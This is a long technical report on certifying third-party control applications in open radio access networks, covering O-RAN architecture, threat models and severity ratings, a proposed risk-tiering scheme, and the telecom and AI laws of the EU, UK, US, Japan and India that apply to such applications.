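# Certifying Third-Party AI Control Applications in Open Telecom Networks

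## How open radio networks let outside software take control

An open radio access network is a mobile network whose operator can combine equipment from several manufacturers and install control software from outside developers. While customers are using the network, that software can change how much power a cell transmits, which cell serves a phone, and whether a cell is on. Certifying such an application means establishing, before and while it runs, that it does what its developer declares and does not damage the service. This was rarely needed when one company supplied the whole radio network and was responsible for all of it.

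### From base station to controller

The radio access network (RAN) is the part of a mobile network that connects phones to the operator by radio. It consists mostly of base stations, the sites whose antennas stand on masts and rooftops. Each base station divides its radio capacity among the phones in its cells. The smallest share is a physical resource block (PRB), a narrow band of frequencies for a very short time, and a 5G base station reassigns these blocks about every millisecond. The base station also sets transmission power and hands a moving phone over to the next cell before the signal fails.

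Wadud, Sinha and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* that the processing unit that did all this in early mobile networks was a black box from a handful of vendors. Operators later moved the processing into shared data centres and then onto ordinary servers. O-RAN, an architecture specified by an industry body of operators and vendors, the O-RAN ALLIANCE, goes further by splitting the base station into three units that different companies can supply. The radio unit (O-RU) sits at the antenna and converts digital data into radio waves and back. The distributed unit (O-DU) handles fast tasks, including allocating PRBs. The central unit (O-CU) handles slower tasks, such as managing connections and handovers.

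O-RAN also adds two controllers that the older designs lacked. Each is a RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), a platform that hosts control applications. *Understanding O-RAN* (2022) distinguishes them by speed. The near-real-time RIC acts in 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and the non-real-time RIC acts in more than 1 second. The *O-RAN Architecture Overview* from O-RAN SC, the community that writes open-source O-RAN software, places the near-real-time RIC on the radio side, with the units of the base station. The non-real-time RIC is a function inside the Service Management and Orchestration framework (SMO), the management system the operator uses to install, configure and remove applications.

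An application takes its name from the place where it runs:

| Application | Where it runs | Speed of its control loop | Where its data comes from | Where its commands go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rApp | Non-real-time RIC, inside the SMO | More than 1 second | R1 | R1, then O1 or A1 |
| xApp | Near-real-time RIC | 10 milliseconds to 1 second | E2 | E2 |
| dApp | The base station's own units | Under 10 milliseconds | E3 (proposed) | E3 (proposed) |

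The letters and numbers in the last two columns name interfaces, the agreed formats in which the parts exchange messages. They change often. The European standards institute ETSI published version 14 of its *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026) in March. By July, the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026) listed version 17. The full set had grown to 162 titles by October, according to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *News & Events* (2026). A contract that requires "O-RAN compliance" without version numbers therefore does little to specify what a supplier must deliver.

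### Two control loops

*The xApp Store* (Rodgers and Harvey, 2025) uses the example of an xApp that steers traffic. The base station measures how busy each cell is and how well each phone receives its signal, and reports these key performance indicators (KPIs) to the near-real-time RIC over E2. The non-real-time RIC sends a policy over A1, which might require a minimum speed for video users. The xApp compares the measurements with the policy and finds, for example, that three phones at the edge of a crowded cell would get better service from an adjacent one. It sends handover commands back over E2, the base station carries them out, and the next measurements show the effect. This loop takes less than a second, so no engineer can approve the individual commands.

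Specifications called "service models" list the measurements a base station will report over E2 and the controls it will accept. Rodgers and Harvey built a test network on open-source software and found that their xApps could monitor it but not control it, partly because the service models lacked the necessary support. They also observed that many existing xApps bypass the RIC's messaging layer and use E2 directly because it is faster. Strictly under the specification, such a program is no longer an xApp, and a reviewer who inspects only the messages that pass through the messaging layer will miss part of what it does.

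For the slower loop, consider a case that is purely illustrative. An operator already runs an application that maximises throughput, the amount of data customers receive per second. An outside vendor now offers a second application, which saves energy by putting cells to sleep when few people need them. Both are rApps. (The same pair could run as xApps, with faster loops and with E2 in place of O1.)

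Base stations send management data, such as traffic counts, alarms and energy use, to the SMO over O1. The energy-saving rApp reads this data through R1, the interface that gives rApps access to the platform's services. It uses several weeks of data to predict that one cell on a business park will be almost empty from nine in the evening, then sends the platform a request through R1 to put the cell to sleep. The SMO passes the new setting to the base station over O1. Alternatively, the non-real-time RIC sends an energy-saving policy over A1 and leaves the details to the near-real-time RIC. The interfaces already support such products. In its July 2026 release, the O-RAN ALLIANCE extended the A1 policy type for energy saving and added "deep hibernate" settings to one of the E2 service models.

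When the cell goes to sleep, its remaining users move to neighbouring cells, which become busier and slower. The throughput application detects the drop and responds, perhaps by raising power or waking the cell. Both applications are working as their developers promised. Wadud and colleagues call such conflicts direct when the applications set the same parameter, indirect when they affect the same KPI through different parameters, and implicit when they interfere through an unintended side effect.

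### Why operators want outside software, and what learning adds

Operators usually open their networks to outside control software to avoid depending on one supplier. An operator that can get this software only from the maker of its base stations must wait for that company to add features and pay the price it sets. In its published Open RAN priorities, Deutsche Telekom asks for RICs that allow "optimization modules customized per operator". Van der Lande, Nichiforov and Lam (2026) surveyed 50 of the largest operators in January 2026 for *How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations* and found that they expect a large shift towards third-party and in-house rApps over two to five years. "We don't want to be locked into a single vendor's ecosystem," an engineering lead at a North American operator told them.

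Ericsson, which sells a platform for rApps, commissioned that survey, so its favourable findings should be discounted somewhat. The survey also includes a contrary view from a director at a Western European operator, who preferred rApps from a large vendor on the grounds that its algorithms are more mature and have learned from more data. Blackman (2026), in *Tuesday (telco diary)*, describes open RAN as moving away from the promise of supplier diversity and towards standard interfaces, as operators weigh the cost and complexity of integration. Standard interfaces support supplier diversity up to a point, because they let operators admit outside applications, but checking those applications can still be expensive.

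Network automation is older than O-RAN. Fourth-generation networks had self-organising network (SON) functions, which adjusted settings by fixed rules. A rule for the business park might put the cell to sleep whenever its PRB use stays under 10 percent for a quarter of an hour. An engineer can read that rule and predict what it will do. A learned model can do better because it can learn that the park is busy on trade-fair days, choose a different threshold for every cell and keep adjusting as habits change. But nobody can predict its behaviour by reading it, so a reviewer has to test it, and the tests may not cover the conditions that matter.

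Learning also makes combinations of applications harder to judge. Wadud and colleagues point out that independent learning agents with competing objectives can settle into unstable equilibria that static priority rules cannot resolve. Of the operators in the survey, 94 percent intend to add a layer of agentic AI (systems that plan and act by themselves) to orchestrate several rApps within two years.

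### The parties

The operator runs the network, is responsible to customers for it and decides whether to admit an application. The platform vendor supplies the SMO and the RICs. Ericsson and Nokia do this, and both also make base stations and offer rApps, so a vendor that controls access to its platform may compete with the developers who want to use it. The application developer can be an independent firm, a base station vendor or the operator's own engineers.

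Test laboratories stand between them. In O-RAN's scheme these are the Open Testing and Integration Centres (OTICs), which can award the O-RAN ALLIANCE's certificates and badges. The ALLIANCE describes them as neutral. The regulator sets the operator's legal duties, for example on security. The ALLIANCE writes specifications but has no power to enforce them. In November 2026 its website listed 27 operators and 221 companies in total.

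### How far deployment has come

By late 2026, rApps are commercial products. AT&T (2025) announced in July 2025 that a third-party rApp had optimised its live network after extensive testing, which it claimed was a world first. The rApp ran on Ericsson's platform over the R1 interface, according to *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (Sbeglia Nin, 2025). Adoption has since begun to speed up among established operators. The market study *RAN Automation, SON, RIC, rApps, xApps & dApps in the AI-RAN Era* (SNS Telecom & IT, 2026) names Verizon, Vodafone, Deutsche Telekom, NTT DoCoMo and Telstra among them. The largest case it describes is Rakuten Mobile in Japan, which built its network from scratch on open interfaces and runs in-house and third-party rApps across 350,000 cells from 10 equipment vendors.

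The supply of rApps has grown too. Ericsson's directory held more than 60 at the time of the AT&T announcement, according to TelecomTV's *AT&T deploys first third-party rApp on live production network via EIAP*. Ericsson and Nokia have since agreed to list applications on each other's platforms, according to Converge Digest's *Nokia and Ericsson open rApp Ecosystems for Autonomous Networks*. But a listing is weak evidence of use. In TelecomTV's *Ericsson launches Agentic rApp as a Service on AWS*, James Crawshaw of the research firm Omdia cautions that many companies claim to provide rApps but only a few have shown them succeeding in production.

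xApps are well behind. SNS Telecom & IT blame reluctance among the vendors of distributed and central units, whose cooperation an xApp needs because its commands end up inside their equipment. Rodgers and Harvey found no marketplace for xApps in 2025 and set out to build a prototype. Most of what researchers know about testing applications and predicting conflicts nevertheless comes from xApps, since open-source RICs let a university run them, and the products that operators are buying are rApps. Anyone who applies the research to a purchase has to carry it across that gap. dApps are newer still: their E3 interface is a recent proposal, which Nokia, NVIDIA and several smaller firms have committed to support.

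Spending on AI-based RAN automation is small compared with spending on the equipment it controls. SNS Telecom & IT expects yearly spending on AI-based RAN automation and optimisation to grow 9 percent a year and reach $1.1 billion by the end of 2030, which implies about $780 million in 2026. That category includes AI upgrades that vendors build into their own base stations, as well as RICs and their applications. In RCR Wireless News' *SMO/RIC-based RAN automation gains momentum (Reader Forum)* (2026), the same firm projects growth of 40 percent a year through 2030 for the narrower group of SMO and RIC platforms and their applications. Tomás (2026), in *Omdia sees RAN growth outside China despite weak global market*, reports an Omdia estimate that the whole RAN market, counting hardware and software but not services, came to $17 billion in the first half of 2026.

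The forecasts deserve suspicion because SNS has already lowered and delayed its own. It once expected spending on RICs, xApps and rApps to reach $120 million in 2023 and nearly $600 million by the end of 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Open RAN Intelligent Controller, xApps & rApps to reach $600 Million*. Its next forecast, which also included SMO software, was about $50 million for 2024 and nearly $700 million for 2027, according to TelecomTV's *Open RAN automation investments set to soar*. The direction of the market is less doubtful than its pace. *The transition from AI-powered C-SON to Non-RT RIC* (2025), from a second analyst firm, Tėral Research, dates the peak in sales of the older AI-powered SON software to 2024, as the shift to the non-real-time RIC began.

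### The life of an application

Every application passes through the same five stages, and the energy-saving rApp can serve to show them.

Before an application runs on the network, the operator onboards it by checking the vendor's package and registering it with the platform. The package contains a manifest, where the developer declares the application's inputs, outputs, controlled parameters and required permissions. In Rodgers and Harvey's prototype store, an xApp that passes the manifest check then runs against a simulated 5G network, and the developer gets a report if the xApp's behaviour differs from the manifest. O-RAN's onboarding specification gives a newly registered package the status "not in use", so at this stage the energy-saving rApp is available to the operator but has not put any cells to sleep.

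At the start stage, the SMO deploys the rApp, connects it to the data it is allowed to read, and records that it is in use. The rApp can then run for years, reading traffic counts and putting cells to sleep every night. Meanwhile, the network around it changes as the operator adds sites, customers change their habits, and other applications arrive that were unknown when the rApp was onboarded.

Updates complicate the approval of an application. The vendor may send a new package, which can go through onboarding again. But R1 also offers separate services for training, storing and deploying machine-learning models, so the model inside an application can change while the program around it stays the same. In the survey by van der Lande and colleagues, 72 percent of operators expected software as a service, in which the supplier updates the product continuously, to become the main way of licensing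 rApps. If they are right, an approval that names only a package version would cover less and less of the software that is running. In July 2026 the ALLIANCE's security group tightened its requirements on unauthorised installation and on failed updates and rollbacks, but these requirements do not address whether a new model behaves as well as the old one.

The last step is removal. The platform deletes the package only after recording that use has stopped. The July 2026 version of the onboarding specification replaced a "forced delete" with a check for current use. Deleting the energy-saving rApp does not by itself wake the cells it put to sleep, because those settings are stored in the base stations. The operator therefore needs a record of what the application changed and a way to reverse those changes.

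## Judging what an application could damage

Before an operator checks a package or runs a test, it has to decide how much scrutiny the application needs. An application that only charts network traffic needs less than one that can switch off cells. To decide, the operator has to know how the application could cause harm and how severe that harm could be.

### Five kinds of adversary

*Mapping the rApp Attack Surface* (Riggio, 2026) sorts the threats from rApps into four categories: weaknesses in the supply chain and onboarding, harmful policies sent over A1, leaks of network data, and attackers moving from one rApp to other rApps or the platform. It attributes these threats to five types of adversary, including one with no hostile intent.

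| Adversary | What has gone wrong | Main control | Limit of that control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious vendor | The developer intends harm | Certification before admission, then monitoring in service | A valid signature shows who published the package, and here the publisher is the problem |
| Compromised build pipeline | An attacker has altered an honest vendor's software before release | Certification before admission, then monitoring in service | The vendor may sign the altered package without noticing |
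| Honest application with too many permissions | The operator has granted more access than the job requires | Minimal permissions, set before the application starts | It fails if nobody reviews the permissions later |
| Attacker in the execution environment | An attacker has broken into the software containers where applications run | Strict isolation between containers | The attacker still inherits the permissions of the application inside |
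| Attacker in the management plane | An attacker has gained control of administrative tools | A fresh identity and permission check on every request | It works only if the operator has set the permissions correctly |

The controls cannot replace one another. Monitoring, for example, is useless against a benign application with too many permissions, because everything the application does is authorised and looks normal. In Riggio's example, an operator hurrying a rollout lets an energy-saving rApp read handover records from the whole network, far more than it needs. Months later, an attacker breaks into the rApp's container and gains all that access.

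*Towards a Zero-Trust Supply-Chain Assurance Rubric for O-RAN RIC Applications* (Chiu, 2026) gives a similar list for xApps and rApps together and adds developers who act under coercion, against whom a vendor's good reputation offers little protection.

An application can also turn harmful after the operator has approved it. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026) covers attackers who alter an application while it is running. The proposed defence compares the running application with a trusted record and, if they differ, isolates it, reduces its permissions or quarantines it. This would not catch malicious code supplied by the vendor, because the unaltered code matches the record. The defence also depends on a trustworthy platform, so it does not help against an attacker in the management plane.

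For xApps, *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) distinguishes between harmful messages, false measurements and malicious control logic. False measurements can make even a benign, unaltered application cause damage. If an energy-saving application receives traffic counts that are far too low, it will put busy cells to sleep while working as its developer intended.

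### Valid commands that do harm

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's security group looks for threats with STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts divide the system into parts joined by interfaces. At each interface, they ask whether somebody could impersonate the sender, alter the message, read it, and so on. This is a good way to find how outsiders could get in.

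Examining only the interface works less well for an rApp that is already inside the network. Suppose a compromised rApp sends an A1 policy that slightly lowers the priority of one group of customers. The sender is genuine, nobody has altered the message, and the rApp has permission to send it. An analyst would find nothing wrong at the interface, yet those customers would get worse service.

The platform may not detect this either. According to Riggio, the open-source non-real-time RIC checks that a new policy has the required fields and that each value lies within its declared range. A policy that cuts a guaranteed data rate by 25 percent passes if the new rate is still within range. The software does not compare the policy with the rApp's earlier policies or with network conditions. The near-real-time RIC then carries out the policy, relying on the non-real-time RIC to have done the necessary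 checks.

Riggio concludes that the ALLIANCE's specifications require no control for three of his four threats. He also concludes that STRIDE has no category for them, but this overstates the gap. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), which reproduces the ALLIANCE's own threat model, covers malicious rApps, trusted rApps that an attacker has compromised, and false A1 policies, which stay in force until a controller changes or deletes them or the near-real-time RIC restarts.

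His claims about controls are better supported, although not all of them are correct. He writes that the specifications do not require code signing, but the O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) now lists it as mandatory. However, the mandatory monitoring on the same list consists of alarms for abnormal resource use and measures to detect authentication attacks and floods of traffic. A well-formed policy containing a bad number would trigger none of these. A reviewer therefore has to ask what is the worst policy the application could send with its permissions.

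### Harm without an attacker

Faulty software can do much of the same damage. In *Open RAN*, Salim and Lin describe tests that National Taiwan University of Science and Technology and the security firms Trend Micro and CTOne ran on the open-source near-real-time RIC. One component of the RIC handles all E2 traffic between the xApps and the base stations, and it crashed when it received a reply to a request that nobody had made. Such messages normally come from base stations, but the component crashed whoever sent them, so a badly written xApp could crash it by accident. Every other xApp on the controller would then lose its connection to the base stations.

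Conflicts like the one between the energy-saving and throughput rApps can also occur without an attacker. ETSI's threat model treats accidental and deliberate conflicts between rApps as the same threat, and describes them as difficult to mitigate because nobody can observe the dependencies.

This limits how far an operator should relax its scrutiny of a trusted vendor. A good record makes malice less likely, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the vendor's code will handle an unexpected message, and almost no evidence of how the application will behave alongside another vendor's product.

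### The dispute over severity

The governments of Australia, India, Japan and the United States (the Quad) assessed these threats in the Quad Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group's *Open RAN Security Report* (2023). The report gives rApps a medium severity rating, on the grounds that they optimise the network and that a compromised one would degrade service without critical effects. Riggio argues for a higher rating.

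But medium is only one of four ratings that the working group combined, and its overall rating for rApp threats is high:

| Rating | rApp | xApp |
|---|---|---|
| Service impact: effect on one customer's session | Medium | Medium |
| Scale of impact: how much of the network suffers | High | Medium |
| **Impact** | **High** | **Medium** |
| Attacker value: how useful the target is to an attacker | High | Medium |
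| Exposure: how many there are and how easily an attacker can reach them | Low | Medium |
| **Likelihood** | **Medium** | **Medium** |
| **Overall risk** | **High** | **Medium** |

If the group had accepted Riggio's argument and raised the service impact to high, neither overall rating would have changed. A better target for criticism is the low exposure rating. The group chose it because rApps run in physically secure data centres, but a malicious vendor doesn't have to break into the building. The operator installs the software for them. (Correcting this would not change the overall rating for rApps either, since it is already at the top of the scale.)

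The disagreement still matters to an operator assessing the risk to its customers. The Quad Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group assumed that a compromised RIC or application could slow a customer's session but would not cut it off. Salim and Lin partly support this assumption. They write that base stations can keep working without E2, so phones may stay connected when the controller fails, although performance may suffer. They add that connected vehicles that rely on E2 services might behave unpredictably.

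That evidence concerns a controller that has gone silent. A controller that sends a wrong command is more dangerous. For example, the Quad report describes saving energy by turning off cells with few users, or reducing their coverage, through the two RICs. If an application turns off the only cell a phone can reach, the session ends. The report rates the potential impact of malicious applications as medium to high because the specifications do not clearly define what applications do.

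Riggio gives two arguments for a higher rating. The first is that harm can outlast the attack. The non-real-time RIC learns from the results of its own policies, so a malicious rApp could train it to behave badly even after the operator removes the rApp. This is plausible, but Riggio argues it from a scenario and did not measure it. His second argument, about privacy, has better support. In his emulated network, an rApp with broad data permissions could reconstruct movement patterns within hours. A scale that measures damage to a customer's session doesn't capture that kind of harm well.

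I would not settle this with a single rating for all rApps, and neither argument requires one.

 Degraded service is a fair expectation of an rApp that adjusts priorities, but not of one that can remove coverage.

The ALLIANCE's severity scale, in the version that ETSI published, is a poor guide here. It rates an interruption of seconds, minutes or hours as low severity and only one of days or weeks as high. It has no criterion for emergency calls, for which a few minutes can be decisive. The number of affected radio and distributed units matters only for threats to those units, the link between them and their timing, so an rApp that can reach a thousand cells scores no worse on that criterion than one that can reach ten.

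The scale also gives a threat a lower severity rating when the specifications already contain controls against it. The Quad working group rejected this approach in an earlier version, reasoning that a control can make an attack less likely but cannot reduce the damage if the attack succeeds. The ALLIANCE planned to update its risk analysis during 2026 to reflect its improved controls. Some severity ratings may therefore fall even though the applications could do as much damage as before.

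### Choosing a tier

Riggio suggests full certification for rApps that can write A1 policies and lighter checks for those that only read or monitor. This is a sensible start, but it has two gaps. An rApp can put cells to sleep through R1 and O1 without writing an A1 policy, and Riggio's own privacy result came from an rApp that only had to read data.

Chiu defines four levels of evidence about where software came from and how its developer built it. The operator sets the required level according to how critical the deployment is, and an application reaches a level only if every type of evidence about it does. Chiu lets the operator decide what counts as critical, and has not tested the scheme on real applications.

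Reviewers may judge that differently. The Quad working group acknowledged that its ratings were partly subjective, and Klement, Brighente and colleagues (2026) find that vulnerability assessment often depends on manual, subjective work that produces inconsistent results. It helps to replace adjectives such as "critical" with questions that two reviewers can answer from the same permissions and network records. The five questions proposed below do this, though no operator has tested them. The last column applies them to the energy-saving rApp, assuming its vendor asks for access to all 400 cells in a city.

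| Question | Answer that counts against the application | Energy-saving rApp |
|---|---|---|
| Can it change anything? | Yes, through any interface | Yes: it puts cells to sleep |
| How many cells can it change? | More than neighbouring cells could cover for | Counts against it: all 400 |
| How fast does it act? | Too fast for staff to stop a bad command | Does not count against it: it submits each night's plan in the afternoon |
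| Can the operator undo its changes? | Only by finding and reversing each one | Counts against it: cells stay asleep if the rApp stops |
| Could a mistake block an emergency call? | Yes, even in one place | Yes: some cells provide the only coverage |

An application that changes nothing goes into the light tier, where the operator checks its package and permissions. If it reads handover records or other data that reveals people's movements, it goes into the standard tier instead, and the extra checks focus on how it handles that data.

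Any application that can change the network starts in the standard tier, which adds sandbox tests. It moves to the full tier if a mistake could block an emergency call, or if at least two of the answers on cells, speed and undoing changes count against it. The full tier adds a study of conflicts with the applications already running, and a limited, closely supervised trial.

The threshold of two is a judgement. An xApp that acts within a fraction of a second but controls only three cells can do only limited damage, and so can a slow rApp with wide reach if staff have time to stop it. When two of these safeguards are missing, the operator is much less able to recover. Emergency calls have a separate rule because good answers to the other questions should not offset the risk to those calls.

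The energy-saving rApp belongs in the full tier on both grounds. A security guard might fall ill at night in a basement on the business park, where the operator's only coverage comes from the sleeping cell. In many countries, the guard's phone could place an emergency call through a competitor's network, but only if that network reaches the basement.

The vendor could bring the rApp down to the standard tier by accepting tighter limits on what it can control. Suppose the operator restricts it to 30 cells, after measurements confirm that neighbouring cells cover the same places and can carry the traffic. The platform rejects requests for any other cell, and the SMO wakes all 30 at six every morning, whatever the rApp does. A mistake would affect fewer people and end by itself. These limits justify a lower tier because they reduce the possible damage, whereas a signature or a background check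 on the vendor only makes an attack less likely.

The platform has to enforce the limits. If the rApp has permission to control 400 cells, the answer to the question about cells is 400, even if the vendor promises to use only 30. A version that only recommends which cells to switch off, based on total traffic per cell, would fall into the light tier, provided engineers actually review its recommendations before acting on them.

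The tier can also change while the software stays the same. If the operator later closes a neighbouring site, a cell that was safe to switch off may become the only one that reaches the basement.

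## Finding out which laws and government rules apply

The operator sets the tier, which determines how closely it examines an application, but the law adds duties that the operator cannot waive. Network law binds the operator because it runs a public service, and product law binds the developer because it sells software. Nearly all of these laws use general terms, so a reviewer usually won't find "rApp" or "RIC" in a statute and has to work out whether a phrase such as "network management system" covers the application.

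### The operator's duties in the European Union

The main EU law on network security is the NIS2 Directive of 2022, which each member state turns into national law. It requires operators to assess the risks to their networks and take proportionate measures to manage them, taking into account the weaknesses and development practices of each direct supplier. It does not itself require applications to be certified, although member states may require certified products in some cases. For the energy-saving rApp, the operator needs a written assessment of both the software and its vendor.

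After a significant incident, the operator must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. NIS2 counts any event that compromises the availability of a service as an incident, whether or not it is an attack, so two non-malicious rApps that send conflicting instructions to the same cell can cause a reportable incident if enough customers lose service.

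The European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 requires providers of voice services to take all necessary measures to keep access to emergency services uninterrupted. The code does not prescribe a test, but an operator that lets an rApp switch off the only cell reaching a basement would struggle to show that it had met this duty.

The security rules may tighten, because the Commission proposed changes to NIS2 and a revised Cybersecurity Act in January 2026. According to Digital Watch's *EU Commission's new guidance to push Cybersecurity Resilience Act*, the package would allow the EU to force mobile networks to move away from high-risk suppliers in third countries. If it passes in that form and covers software, an operator might have to remove an application that works properly because of who made it.

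### The developer's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) applies to manufacturers that sell "products with digital elements" in the EU. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the Commission's guidance includes standalone software, so an rApp can be a product without any hardware. Its developer must assess the cybersecurity risks, design against them and fix vulnerabilities for a support period that normally lasts at least five years. The developer must also keep a software bill of materials, which lists the software's components, and declare that the product conforms.

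These main duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026) notes that the reporting duties also cover products already on the market. If the energy-saving vendor learns today that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its rApp, it has 24 hours to send a first warning, even if it sold the rApp years ago.

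The CRA lets most developers assess their own products but sets stricter procedures for "important" products. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) defines one such category, network management systems, as products that manage connected network elements "by monitoring them and controlling their network operations and configuration". Its examples include controllers for software-defined networking, an older technique for steering data traffic from a central program. An SMO fits this definition closely and the two RICs probably do too, although the regulation names none of them.

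The rApp is harder to classify. It monitors cells and changes their configuration, which favours including it, but the regulation classifies a product by its core functionality, and being able to perform a category's functions is not enough. The regulation gives the example of a security tool that can gather and analyse data like a security monitoring system but exists mainly to coordinate responses. Such a tool generally falls outside the monitoring category. The energy-saving vendor could similarly argue that the SMO manages the network while its rApp only decides when a cell should sleep. That argument is reasonable for an rApp that sends requests through R1, but weaker for an xApp that controls base stations directly over E2.

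The answer affects cost because the maker of a network management system generally needs an outside assessor. It can still assess itself if it fully applies a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance. ETSI planned to publish such a standard in the second half of 2026. Its April draft, *Essential cybersecurity requirements for Network Management Systems (NMS)* (2026), includes a telecom network among its use cases and has requirements on secure updates, logging, user roles and high availability. A developer that expects its product to fall into this category should check whether the final standard has been published, and book an assessor if it has not.

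Which rules apply also depends on how the operator obtains the application. If its own engineers write an rApp for its own network, nobody places a product on the market, so the CRA does not apply, but NIS2 still does. If a platform vendor builds an outside rApp into its SMO, the vendor must consider the rApp's security when assessing the whole product. It is less clear how the CRA applies if the developer runs the software in its own cloud and sells only the service. The CRA covers remote processing that a product depends on, but not every online service, so the contract should identify which parts the developer regards as its product.

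All this evidence would help an operator. Riggio notes that O-RAN's specifications do not set how deeply anyone must vet a package for malicious logic, so operators depend on their vendors' trustworthiness. The CRA requires the vendor to do security work that an authority can inspect, but it does not require anyone to test whether the rApp chooses the right cells. A retrained model that does the same job less well would not necessarily need a new assessment, because the CRA's criterion is whether a change affects cybersecurity compliance or the product's intended purpose.

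### Does the AI Act treat the application as high-risk?

The EU's AI Act reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the date to 2 December 2027. The date was moved partly because European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

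In May 2026, the European Commission set out its reading of the category in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists three conditions, all of which a system must meet. The developer must intend it as a safety component, its use must concern the management and operation of the infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be a "critical entity", a status that member states assign under a separate directive. The same rApp could therefore be high-risk at one operator and not at another. An operator may keep its status confidential and require high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents.

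Most applications would not meet the safety component condition. The draft limits safety components to systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, such as an AI fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre, and excludes systems that optimise performance, efficiency or cost. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples for this category, places AI that optimises a network or predicts its load outside the category. The energy-saving rApp does both and the throughput rApp optimises the network, so neither is high-risk under the current draft.

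There is also a reasonable argument that the energy-saving rApp is a safety component. The Act's definition includes components whose failure endangers people's health and safety. In the Commission's road traffic examples, a system that gives some road users priority is high-risk partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances. A traffic optimiser is not high-risk, because it only provides analysis and does not directly change how traffic is managed. The rApp does change the network directly, and if it turns off the wrong cell, people in that area may be unable to call an ambulance.

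The specific telecom example probably outweighs these analogies for an ordinary optimiser, but it is less reassuring for an rApp that can remove a place's only coverage. The guidelines are also a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts. A developer should write down why it considers its application outside the category and give the operator a copy. Its argument would be stronger if the rApp were restricted to cells whose neighbours cover the same places, which the operator could also do to lower the rApp's tier.

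If an application is classed as high-risk, the developer checks its own compliance with the requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping and accuracy, so this status would not lead to an outside certificate either. The operator must monitor the system, keep its logs and assign people to oversee it. Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from these duties unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

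### The United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and India

Governments amend telecom rules often, and an operator should confirm the current text before relying on a threshold or deadline below.

The main UK rules are in the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, which rewrote the security duties in the Communications Act 2003, and in regulations made in 2022. Operators must identify and reduce the risk of a "security compromise", which includes anything that compromises the network's availability, performance or functionality. An rApp that degrades the network's performance therefore meets the definition even if no attacker is involved.

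The regulations require operators to review their risks in writing at least once a year, control risks from suppliers, and run tests that imitate an attacker's techniques. These tests are of the operator's network and don't test every new application. Neither the Act nor the regulations require a product certificate or mention RICs. A code of practice gives detailed measures, and an operator that departs from it may have to explain why to the regulator, Ofcom, which can fine it up to 10 percent of its turnover.

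In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has rules on network outages and suppliers. Operators must report outages regardless of cause. They have two hours to notify the FCC after discovering an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and affects 900,000 user-minutes (for example, 10,000 users for 90 minutes). Lower thresholds apply to some failures that affect emergency calls. The FCC also lists equipment and services that it considers a threat to national security, and the Commerce Department can prohibit deals for technology from countries it classes as foreign adversaries, so an rApp could be ruled out because of its ownership before anyone tests it. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that an older wiretapping law obliges operators to secure their networks, but it withdrew that ruling in November 2025.

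In 2022, the US security agencies NSA and CISA published non-binding guidance, *Open Radio Access Network Security Considerations*, with a section on rApps and xApps. They recommend that applications and platforms authenticate each other, and that operators protect the data the applications use. They also ask the industry to develop independent evaluation, vulnerability assessments, software bills of materials and a common approach to secure onboarding. For machine learning, they advise hardening models against poisoned data and training supervised models, such as deep neural networks, offline on known data before deployment.

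The NSA and CISA guidance also covers the conflict in the illustrative case. It recommends measures against conflicting policies and parameters to prevent outages where several vendors' applications work together. The Quad's security report also mentions the applications, but it is an assessment and creates no duties. An operator can make either document's recommendations binding by writing them into a purchase contract.

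Japan sets technical standards and screens suppliers. The Telecommunications Business Act requires operators to keep their facilities up to the ministry's standards and to report serious accidents. For voice services that carry emergency calls, an accident is serious if it disrupts service for at least 30,000 users for at least an hour. The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 requires designated operators to notify the government before they install certain critical equipment or outsource its maintenance. They must then normally wait 30 days while officials review the plan.

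That review assesses the risk of outside interference through the supplier and provides little information about how an application will behave. Neither Act mentions RICs, so the ministry's detailed equipment rules determine whether the notification duty covers a RIC or an application running on it. Before signing a contract, an operator should ask the ministry whether the duty applies, especially if the developer will operate the rApp remotely.

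India relies more on certificates. Its mandatory testing scheme requires makers and importers to certify listed telecom equipment before sale, with separate security requirements for some types. Since 2021, operators have also needed government approval of new equipment and its source before connecting it to their networks. The Telecommunications Act 2023, which is replacing the older legislation in stages, defines equipment to include software integral to it. This definition fits a RIC sold with its software better than an rApp that an operator buys separately and can remove. Whether a product needs a certificate depends on the current equipment lists, and a developer that believes it needs none should get confirmation in writing.

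India's 2024 cybersecurity rules give operators six hours to report a security incident, so the operator that admitted the energy-saving rApp to its network may have to report an incident before it knows whether the rApp caused it.

### Should industry run certification?

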